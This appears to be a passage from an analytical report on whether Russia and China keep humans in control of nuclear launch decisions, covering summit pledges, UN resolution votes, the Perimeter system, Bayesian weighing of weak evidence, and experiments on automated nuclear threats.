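The day after the summit, Bessent described a separate understanding between Trump and Xi. *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, another Reuters story, published by The Straits Times, quotes him telling CNBC that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". (SI, for "super intelligence", is the Trump administration's name for AI.) In the same interview, he said both sides agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

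The first version covers any military decision in which AI plays a part, while the second covers only the launch of major operations. A nuclear strike would surely count as major, but the new understanding is weaker on nuclear strikes than the 2024 pledge, because a person can be "involved" without being in control, as when an officer has ten seconds to approve a computer's recommendation.

The first version, a promise to involve people in every military decision, might add something to the Lima pledge because it isn't limited to the use of nuclear weapons. If software on its own raised a missile force's alert level or sent mobile launchers out of their bases, that would break the broader promise but not the Lima pledge, since no one would have decided to use a weapon. An automatic alert could be dangerous if the other side took it for preparation to attack.

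Beijing does not seem to have confirmed any of this. No written statement released after the talks included the understanding, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes Xinhua's version, in which Xi told Trump that the two countries should "ensure that AI remains under human control". This is compatible with Bessent's account, but Xi had used nearly the same words in September, and they don't mention military decisions. Reuters reported that Trump said he and Xi agreed that guardrails for AI were good.

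Bessent was well placed to know what was said. He travelled with Trump and, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*, is the lead American official on relations with China and had set up the AI dialogue with Vice Premier He Lifeng. But he was presenting the agreement as one of the main achievements of a trip that produced few others. For now, his account is best treated as an American report of a conversation, which is much weaker evidence of China's position than a line in China's own readout.

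TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that neither government has explained how the arrangement would work or be monitored. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that without clear limits on which decisions must stay with people, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on machine recommendations. Luzin has the same worry about Russian officers, and a promise of human involvement does little to address it.

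### How Russia and China voted at the United Nations

In December 2025, the UN General Assembly adopted its first resolution on AI in nuclear command, which Mexico proposed, by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. None of the nine nuclear-armed states supported it. According to the United Nations, Russia, the United States, Britain and France voted against it. Israel and North Korea also voted against it. RSIS (2026), a research school in Singapore, lists China, India and Pakistan among the states that abstained.

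These votes are poor evidence of which states accept human control. In the preamble, the Assembly cites affirmations of it by the United States, China, France and Britain, but none of the four voted in favour.

The resolution's scope is the more likely obstacle. The Assembly demands human control and oversight of nuclear "command, control and communications systems", not only of the decision to use the weapons. It also urges nuclear-weapon states to publish policies that put this into practice and, where security allows, to inform other states about them voluntarily. Outsiders could compare published policies with other evidence, which none of the other pledges makes possible. Publishing such policies would be a large step for China, which has not published a crew procedure for its warning system.

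India gave the fullest explanation for abstaining in *First Committee, 23rd plenary meeting* (2025), an automatic transcript of the United Nations disarmament committee. Its delegate said that humans would make any Indian decision to use nuclear weapons, but argued that states do not yet share an understanding of the concepts involved and that AI might improve nuclear command. China may have abstained for similar reasons, though India's explanation can't establish that.

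Some supporters also criticized the resolution. Egypt regretted that Mexico had made the draft much less ambitious to win over the nuclear powers, which still did not support it. Switzerland thought the text did not address what human control requires for nuclear weapons specifically. The Swiss objection is a good one, because a state could accept the resolution's demand and still disagree about whether, for example, a duty officer must be able to stop a warning.

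The committee vote had been 115 to 8, with 44 abstentions, according to Reaching Critical Will's *First Committee Monitor, Vol. 23, No. 6*. *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (Klare, 2025) dates that vote to 6 November, but the transcript shows delegates explaining their votes on 3 November.

Russia also opposed a broader resolution on military AI, which the Netherlands and South Korea promoted. In committee, more than 160 states voted for it, and only Russia, the United States, Israel, North Korea and Burundi voted against it. The American delegation feared that the resolution would lead toward a global regime with centralised control over a critical technology.

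Russia's reasons may be different. Reaching Critical Will's *Draft Resolutions, Voting Results, and Explanations of Vote from First Committee 2025* (2025) records that Russia explained its vote and was one of four states that requested separate votes on the text or parts of it. It can't have objected to every line, because three of the paragraphs that went to a separate committee vote drew no votes against. Russia also requested votes on that year's resolution on autonomous weapons. It contests these texts closely, but two votes against resolutions don't show that it wants machines to make nuclear decisions, especially when the United States cast the same two votes.

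### Where this leaves Russia

The Assembly cites affirmations of human control from four of the five nuclear powers that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises, but none from Russia. The drafters were collecting such statements and calling for more, so they probably knew of no clear Russian one. Their list may be incomplete, though, because the preamble names four states and SIPRI's count of just over half of the nuclear-armed states means at least five. The fifth may be India.

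Russia's decree leaves the decision to use nuclear weapons to the president. It does not mention machines, but it is binding, which makes it firmer in that respect than China's pledge, a sentence in a meeting summary. Karakayev's defence of human duty shifts is a commander's opinion about staffing and does not commit the state to anything.

We can only infer why Russia has not joined the other four. One likely reason is that it has lacked an occasion. China's pledge came out of a summit with the American president at a time when Washington and Moscow had no strategic stability talks. This can't be the whole explanation, because Russia could have made the promise alone at any time without giving up much.

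Perimeter may be another reason Russia has not promised human control. A promise would invite questions about how the system starts, and Russia benefits from leaving adversaries unsure. If Hoffman's account of a human crew is right, Russia could truthfully repeat the Lima sentence without changing the system. If it is wrong, Russia would have to argue that switching the system on counts as the human decision to use nuclear weapons.

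In the dialogue that the three presidents promised in Shenzhen, American and Chinese officials could ask Russia to agree to the sentence. A refusal would be hard to interpret, since Russia might simply want something in return. If Russia agreed, it would have made the same commitment China made in 2024, which covers the final decision to use nuclear weapons but not the software used in the steps before it.

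## Combining weak evidence into a judgement

No outsider can inspect the software in a Russian or Chinese command post, and none of the pledges on human control would change that. Any estimate of what the software does therefore has to combine many pieces of evidence that are weak for different reasons.

### What each kind of evidence can show

The table ranks six kinds of evidence, strongest first, by how much they can show about equipment in service.

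| Evidence | What it can show | Typical error | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observed hardware | That something exists, where it is and how big it is | Guessing what is inside | A photograph of a closed silo doesn't show whether its missile has a warhead |
| Official texts | What a state permits or promises | Treating a missing detail as a fact about the equipment | Russia's decree leaves out Perimeter, which Russian commanders say exists |
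| Intelligence summaries without sources | What an agency with secret information believes | Repeating an estimate as if it were an observation | The 90-second detection time for Chinese satellites, which the Pentagon qualifies with "reportedly" |
| Military journals | What specialists want or think possible | Taking a proposal for equipment | The Chinese models that fuse sensor data to recognise missiles |
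| Officials' boasts | What a government wants others to believe | Taking the claim at face value | A Russian deputy minister's claim that Russia's warning satellites were as good as America's |
| Press reports | That someone made a claim, and when | Counting copies of a story as confirmation | The $60 million price of the Vympel contract, which seems to come from one newspaper |

The ranking of the six kinds of evidence depends on the question. Observed hardware is excellent evidence that China has built silos but nearly useless for finding AI, because a radar with a neural network in its processor looks the same from orbit as one without. Military journals are much better for finding AI, since they at least describe software. None of the six is likely to settle whether a launch order can go out without a person's involvement. Settling that would take something like a written crew procedure.

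Sources of the same kind also vary in quality. A statement against the speaker's own interest is stronger evidence than a boast, so Yesin's admission that few missiles would be left for Perimeter to launch is useful. A press interview that names a product and its maker, like the one about AI in Russia's warning radars, can be better evidence than a general journal article about future war.

Intelligence summaries are the hardest evidence to weigh, because the published wording can look the same whether the agency has an intercepted message, a source inside the programme, or only public news reports.

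### Common errors of inference

The most common error is to treat a research paper as evidence of a deployed system. A method usually has to get through laboratory tests, trials on real equipment, a purchase and crew training before anyone relies on it, and many never get that far. *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Operations* (McDonnell, Chesnut and colleagues, 2023), a CNA study for the US State Department, avoids this error by rating each project's progress, from "exploring" through "pursuing" to "implemented". For example, it cites research on neural networks by staff of the Rocket Force's engineering university and concludes only that China is "almost certainly exploring" AI to find mobile targets. A hurried reader may take "almost certainly" to mean that China has such a system, when it applies only to exploring one.

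Another error is to translate *avtomatizirovanny* ("automated") as "autonomous", which loses the Russian word's normal implication that people are involved. English writers can cause the same confusion. Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019), in *A Stable Nuclear Future*, generally use both words for older rule-based systems that perform tasks on their own, sometimes under human supervision. Their paper is clear because they define their terms, but a reader in 2026 who sees one of its sentences quoted alone will probably think of machine learning. SIPRI's 2019 volume on AI and nuclear risk includes a separate box on "automatic, automated, autonomous". The safest check is to find the original word and then ask what the machine does and what people still do.

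Analysts also assume that the other side thinks as they do, which could have misled them about Perimeter. Former Soviet officers said that the system was meant to influence Soviet leaders, according to Horowitz and colleagues. If retaliation was certain anyway, those leaders would feel less pressure to launch on an ambiguous warning. An American analyst in the mid-1980s might instead have assumed that such a system would be meant to deter an attack, which is pointless if nobody knows about it, and wrongly taken Soviet silence as proof that it didn't exist.

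Soviet leaders made a similar mistake with VRYAN, a computer program the KGB developed to track the balance of strength with the United States and warn when the Soviet Union would need to strike first. Intelligence officers tended to submit information that fitted their leaders' belief that Washington wanted the ability to win with a first strike, and the program's results then reinforced that belief. In 1983 the Soviet military allegedly raised the readiness of some forces because it feared that a NATO exercise, Able Archer, was cover for a real attack.

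Zatsepina (2026), in *Waltzing into uncertainty*, argues that this kind of misunderstanding could get worse if states build AI on different ideas of deterrence. In Russian military writing, "strategic deterrence" continues in both peace and war and includes non-military measures, so a Russian program might classify an action as routine pressure when a Western one would classify it as preparation for war. Her article is a good reason to question Western assumptions about Russian behaviour, but she makes no empirical claims about AI in Russia's nuclear decisions, so it is not evidence about Russian software. The difference can also be exaggerated, since an American could easily share the Russian radar executive's wish to leave decisions on warning data to people.

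The last common error is to count several articles that rely on one source as separate sources. Horowitz and colleagues write that Chinese officials worry more about missed attacks than about false alarms, and Richter and Tom make a similar claim. Both rely on Saalman's 2018 work. A third article that cited the first two would look well supported but add no new evidence.

### How far silence should move an estimate

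Probability helps here, mainly because it forces an assessor to say how likely the evidence would be if the claim were false. The rule is

odds after the evidence = odds before × (chance of the evidence if the claim is true ÷ chance of the evidence if it is false)

Suppose we start from a 10% chance that a state lets AI decide on a nuclear launch, and nobody has found any public sign of it. Such a state would probably keep this secret, so we assume an 80% chance of seeing no public sign if the claim is true. If the claim is false, there is little to reveal, so we assume a 95% chance, with the other 5% allowing for bluffs and false rumours.

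Among 1,000 hypothetical states like this one, 100 would let AI decide, and 80 of those would be silent about it. Of the 900 that would not, 855 would also be silent. AI would therefore decide in 80 of the 935 silent states, so silence lowers the estimate only from 10% to about 8.6%.

All these numbers are invented, so it is worth changing them.

| Chance before | Chance of silence if AI decides | Chance of silence if it doesn't | Chance after |
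|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 80% | 95% | 8.6% |
| 10% | 50% | 95% | 5.5% |
| 10% | 95% | 95% | 10% |
| 10% | 99% | 90% | 10.9% |
| 2% | 80% | 95% | 1.7% |
| 30% | 80% | 95% | 26.5% |

The starting estimate affects the result far more than the silence does. Two people who start at 30% and 2% will still disagree after accounting for the same silence. Silence can even raise the estimate slightly, as in the fourth row, if states without such a system tend to publicly deny having one.

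A pledge can be somewhat better evidence. Suppose a state that lets AI decide would promise human control 30% of the time, and a state that doesn't would promise it 60% of the time. A promise would then lower the estimate that a state lets AI decide from 10% to about 5%, even though nobody could check it. This is one reason to distinguish China, which made such a promise in 2024, from Russia, which seems not to have done so. But the difference is small, and it would disappear if both kinds of state were equally likely to make the promise.

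### How far published research should move an estimate

The claim that a state has put machine learning into service somewhere in its warning sensors is more ordinary, so it deserves a higher starting probability, say 60%. The state's engineers have published papers on the subject. We might put the chance of that at 90% if the software is in service and 60% if it isn't, since academies publish on many things their armed forces never buy. The estimate then rises to 0.54 ÷ (0.54 + 0.24), or about 69%.

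| Chance before | Chance of papers if in service | Chance of papers if not | Chance after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 90% | 60% | 69% |
| 60% | 90% | 85% | 61% |
| 60% | 90% | 30% | 82% |
| 60% | 50% | 70% | 52% |
| 30% | 90% | 60% | 39% |

The second row is probably the most realistic for China, where military academies publish so much that papers on missile recognition would appear almost regardless of what the warning centre uses. The fourth row describes a state that classifies its research as it nears deployment, so published papers would suggest that the method was still at an early stage.

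Rare evidence can move an estimate much more. A contract to retrain a model at a named warning centre might have a 30% chance of becoming public if the model were in service, and perhaps a 2% chance if it were not. Finding one would raise the estimate from 60% to about 96%. An assessor with limited time should therefore look for contracts, training courses and accident reports before reading more papers on algorithms.

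Double counting is the most damaging error at this stage. Three independent papers that each multiplied the odds by 1.5 would raise the estimate from 60% to about 84%. But Li Wenjie led three of the Chinese studies of false alarms, so they add little to one another, and an estimate near 69%, which one such paper would give alone, is more reasonable.

### Which states have a reason to automate

One source for the starting estimate is theory about why states automate. Horowitz and colleagues think the decision depends on how confident a state is that enough of its weapons would survive a first strike to retaliate. A confident state gains little from more automation and still has to accept the risk of accidents, while a state that fears a disarming strike may accept more risk to keep its ability to retaliate. It might automate more of its early warning, deploy uncrewed vehicles armed with nuclear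 weapons, let weapons select targets, or move towards automated launch.

NTI's *Risky Business* reports Horowitz as saying that leaders who feel less secure about retaliation are more likely to use autonomous systems in their nuclear forces. Horowitz's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (2026) repeats the idea more cautiously, saying it "appears" that more confident states are less likely to adopt AI in dangerous ways. He then discussed the article on a Texas National Security Review podcast, *Challenges and Opportunities for AI in Military Systems* (2026). All three sources give one scholar's views over several years, so together they count as one theory.

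Perimeter fits the theory well, since the Soviet Union built it out of fear that a first strike would kill its leaders. But Horowitz and his colleagues had Perimeter in mind when they set out the theory, so the fit is only weak evidence for it.

China is a better test of the theory, and the result is mixed. For decades, its small, vulnerable force gave it as strong a motive to automate as any nuclear state had, yet there is no good evidence that it built anything like Perimeter. When its leaders became more worried, they built silos, warheads and warning sensors. Warning sensors are a form of automation, but every nuclear power with the money wants better ones, so counting them would make the theory fit almost any modernisation programme. The theory is more useful as a claim about launch alone, and the Chinese case counts against that claim.

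The opposing view is that leaders who distrust their subordinates will also distrust machines. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) give a version of this view in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, writing that political leaders are "often loath to cede personal control over crucial policy decisions". Horowitz and colleagues had earlier concluded nearly the opposite about regimes that fear a coup, which might automate their nuclear forces so that a few trusted people could control them without relying on the officer corps.

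Both can be right, because automation can restrict a launch as well as start one. Electronic locks and direct links to the launchers let a suspicious leader bypass his generals while keeping the decision for himself. A machine that decides on its own would take that decision away from him, and he would still have to trust the people who programmed it, maintained it and switched it on. After the purges in the Rocket Force, Xi has little reason to trust its software more than its reportedly faulty silo lids. Fear of a coup is therefore a reason to expect level 3 automation, where a machine transmits a human order, and a much weaker reason to expect level 4, where the machine decides.

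Experiments on trust support part of this. Horowitz and colleagues cite work by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, who found that people preferred human forecasters even after watching an algorithm do better. People also lost confidence in an algorithm faster than in a person after seeing each make a mistake. But once people trust a machine, they may stop questioning it. In 2003, American Patriot air defence crews shot down two friendly aircraft after trusting incorrect radar signals, although the crews made the final decision to fire.

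Nobody can watch an automated launch system succeed in a nuclear war, so leaders have no experience that would overcome their distrust of it. But warning officers may see their software correctly identify test launches and satellites for years. This is a reason to start with a low probability that a machine decides on launch, and a much higher probability that people rely heavily on a machine's advice.

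### CNA's comparison of three countries

McDonnell and colleagues attempted a more systematic comparison of the United States, Russia and China. Their comparison, completed in 2022, draws on open sources in English, Russian and Mandarin and covers eight functions, from targeting and early warning to communications and damage assessment. For many entries, they gave the stage the work had reached and a term for how likely they thought this was. The likelihood terms come from American intelligence, where "almost certainly" means 95–99%, "very likely" 80–95% and "roughly even" 45–55%.

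| Function | United States | Russia | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early warning | Definitely combines sensor data with "classic AI" | Very likely pursuing AI in its warning radars | Roughly even chance of pursuing AI |
| Advice to leaders | Unclear whether AI tools for other operations will be used | Almost certainly has AI-enabled systems in its national defence centre | Very likely exploring AI to combine data for commanders |
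| Sending orders | Has automated its launch messages with classic AI | Almost certainly uses AI to transmit launch orders | Almost certainly uses classic AI for land-based missiles |

The conclusion that all three countries have put AI into nuclear command depends on a very broad definition of AI. McDonnell and colleagues count any computer that performs tasks "commonly associated with intelligent beings", which includes the American air defence network of the 1950s. Their "classic AI" is mostly what other writers call automation by fixed rules.

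The label covers systems as simple as Russia's Signal-A, in which equipment at the launcher stores several sets of flight plans. A launch order contains the number of a plan, and the missile switches to that flight path within 10 to 15 seconds. This automation is fast and useful, but looking up a numbered plan requires no learning and very little intelligence.

The evidence also differs greatly between the countries. For American early warning, one source is an author's visit to a radar station on Cape Cod. The Russian entry on warning radars cites a single TASS report. For China, McDonnell and colleagues say they found no credible Chinese source showing direct work on AI for early warning. They inferred a roughly even chance from China's general enthusiasm for military AI and its complaints about weak warning. "Roughly even" is an honest description of that judgement, but quoting it later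 as "a 50% chance" may make it sound like a measurement.

The Russian entries on the national defence centre in Moscow rest on less evidence than they appear to. Five entries, on planning, intelligence, the shared picture of events, strategic warning and advice to leaders, use the words "almost certainly implemented". All five cite the same article from the Regnum news agency and the same pages of CNA's 2021 study of Russian AI. That study says in one place that the centre "purportedly uses" AI. The wording became much firmer between 2021 and 2023, although it was based on the same news article, and at least two people worked on both studies.

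Suppose the chance that the centre uses AI was 50% before the Regnum article, and the article was twice as likely to appear if the claim was true. The article raises the chance to 67%. Treating the five entries as independent confirmations of equal strength would raise it to 97%, which is within the range for "almost certainly".

Even if the centre does use AI, we could infer little from that about nuclear weapons. McDonnell and colleagues write in a note that they have "no evidence" of AI in the centre's nuclear section.

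They also listed ways the three countries might use AI in about 2035, and discussed the lists with outside experts at two one-day workshops. The Russian list includes a system that would conditionally delegate authority to release nuclear weapons. Citing this as a forecast would be a serious mistake, because they describe the lists as a starting point for discussion and not as their best guess.

The comparison offers some evidence on the theory about fear of a disarming strike. McDonnell and colleagues say Russia's main motive is to protect its ability to retaliate, as Horowitz would expect. For China, they put more weight on the wish not to be left behind by other countries. The United States, which should have the least reason to fear such a strike, is exploring or using AI in as many areas as any other country. But it publishes far more about its military AI, so a count of known projects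 may measure openness more than automation.

### Threats that depend on a machine

A state might also automate launch to frighten an opponent. A threat to use nuclear weapons against a nuclear-armed country is hard to believe, because carrying it out could be suicidal. A computer would not hesitate for that reason unless someone programmed it to. Schwartz and Horowitz therefore asked whether people would find a nuclear threat more convincing if a machine would carry it out.

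Schwartz and Horowitz (2025) tested this in Britain in *Out of the Loop*. In their scenario, Russia invades Estonia in 2030, and Putin warns NATO against using missiles or strike aircraft there. In the first version, he does not mention nuclear weapons. In the others, he threatens to launch at least one nuclear weapon at NATO targets, either by his own decision or through an AI system that launches automatically when Russian sensors detect the forbidden action.

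Schwartz and Horowitz ran three studies. In September 2023, 800 members of the public read the vague threat and then one of the two nuclear threats. The second study, in February 2024, had about 1,060 participants and dropped a line saying that a computer rather than Putin would make the final decision, because that line might have exaggerated the effect. In October 2024, 117 members of Parliament read both nuclear threats in random order.

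In the first study, an explicit nuclear threat made a large difference whether or not it was automated. After the vague threat, 35% of people thought Russia would probably use a nuclear weapon if NATO crossed the line. After an explicit one, 56% did, and support for crossing the line fell from 54% to 45%. Automation added to this effect. People who read about the automated threat put the chance of a Russian nuclear strike 12.3 percentage points higher than those who read that Putin would decide. They were also more likely to strongly oppose crossing the line (20%, compared with 10.9%).

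The 2026 article reports a similar gap of just over 13 points among more than 1,000 members of the public. Members of Parliament were nine points more likely to support backing down when the threat was automated, a difference of roughly ten of the 117. But on average they did not find the automated threat more believable. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the politicians may have felt less certain about a machine, or worried that nobody can bargain with one. That is plausible, but the result fits poorly with a theory in which automation works by making the threat more credible.

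In the scenario, people were also told that British and American intelligence had confirmed that the system was on, which removed the hardest problem for anyone making such a threat. In reality a government would struggle to prove this, because publishing the code would expose weaknesses. Horowitz and colleagues compared this in 2019 to a game of chicken in which a driver tears out the steering wheel but can't throw it out of the window for the other driver to see. A state that gained from the threat would also have a reason to bluff.

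The experiments measured how British people react to a threat. They suggest a possible motive for Russian or Chinese leaders to build the machine, but provide no direct evidence on whether those leaders would build it. The motive suits Russia better than China. Schwartz and Horowitz think automated threats would tempt states that were losing a conventional war or wanted to seize territory, and China's promise of no first use would make such a threat hard to explain.

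Public silence is good evidence against an automated system meant for blackmail, but very poor evidence against one meant for retaliation. A machine built to frighten an opponent is useless if the opponent hasn't heard of it, so if a state had one, there might be only a 10% chance of public silence about it. Under the earlier assumptions, silence would then lower the estimated probability that the state has such a machine from 10% to about 1%. A machine built to reassure a state's own leaders, as Soviet officers described Perimeter, could stay secret for years, so silence would hardly change the estimate.

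An announcement would be harder to judge because a state without such a system might bluff. Suppose a state with one would announce it 60% of the time. If only 5% of states without one would bluff, an announcement would raise a 10% estimate to 57%. If 20% would bluff, it would raise the estimate only to 25%. An assessor would then need to know whether the state had tested the system, trained people to maintain it or changed how its forces operate.
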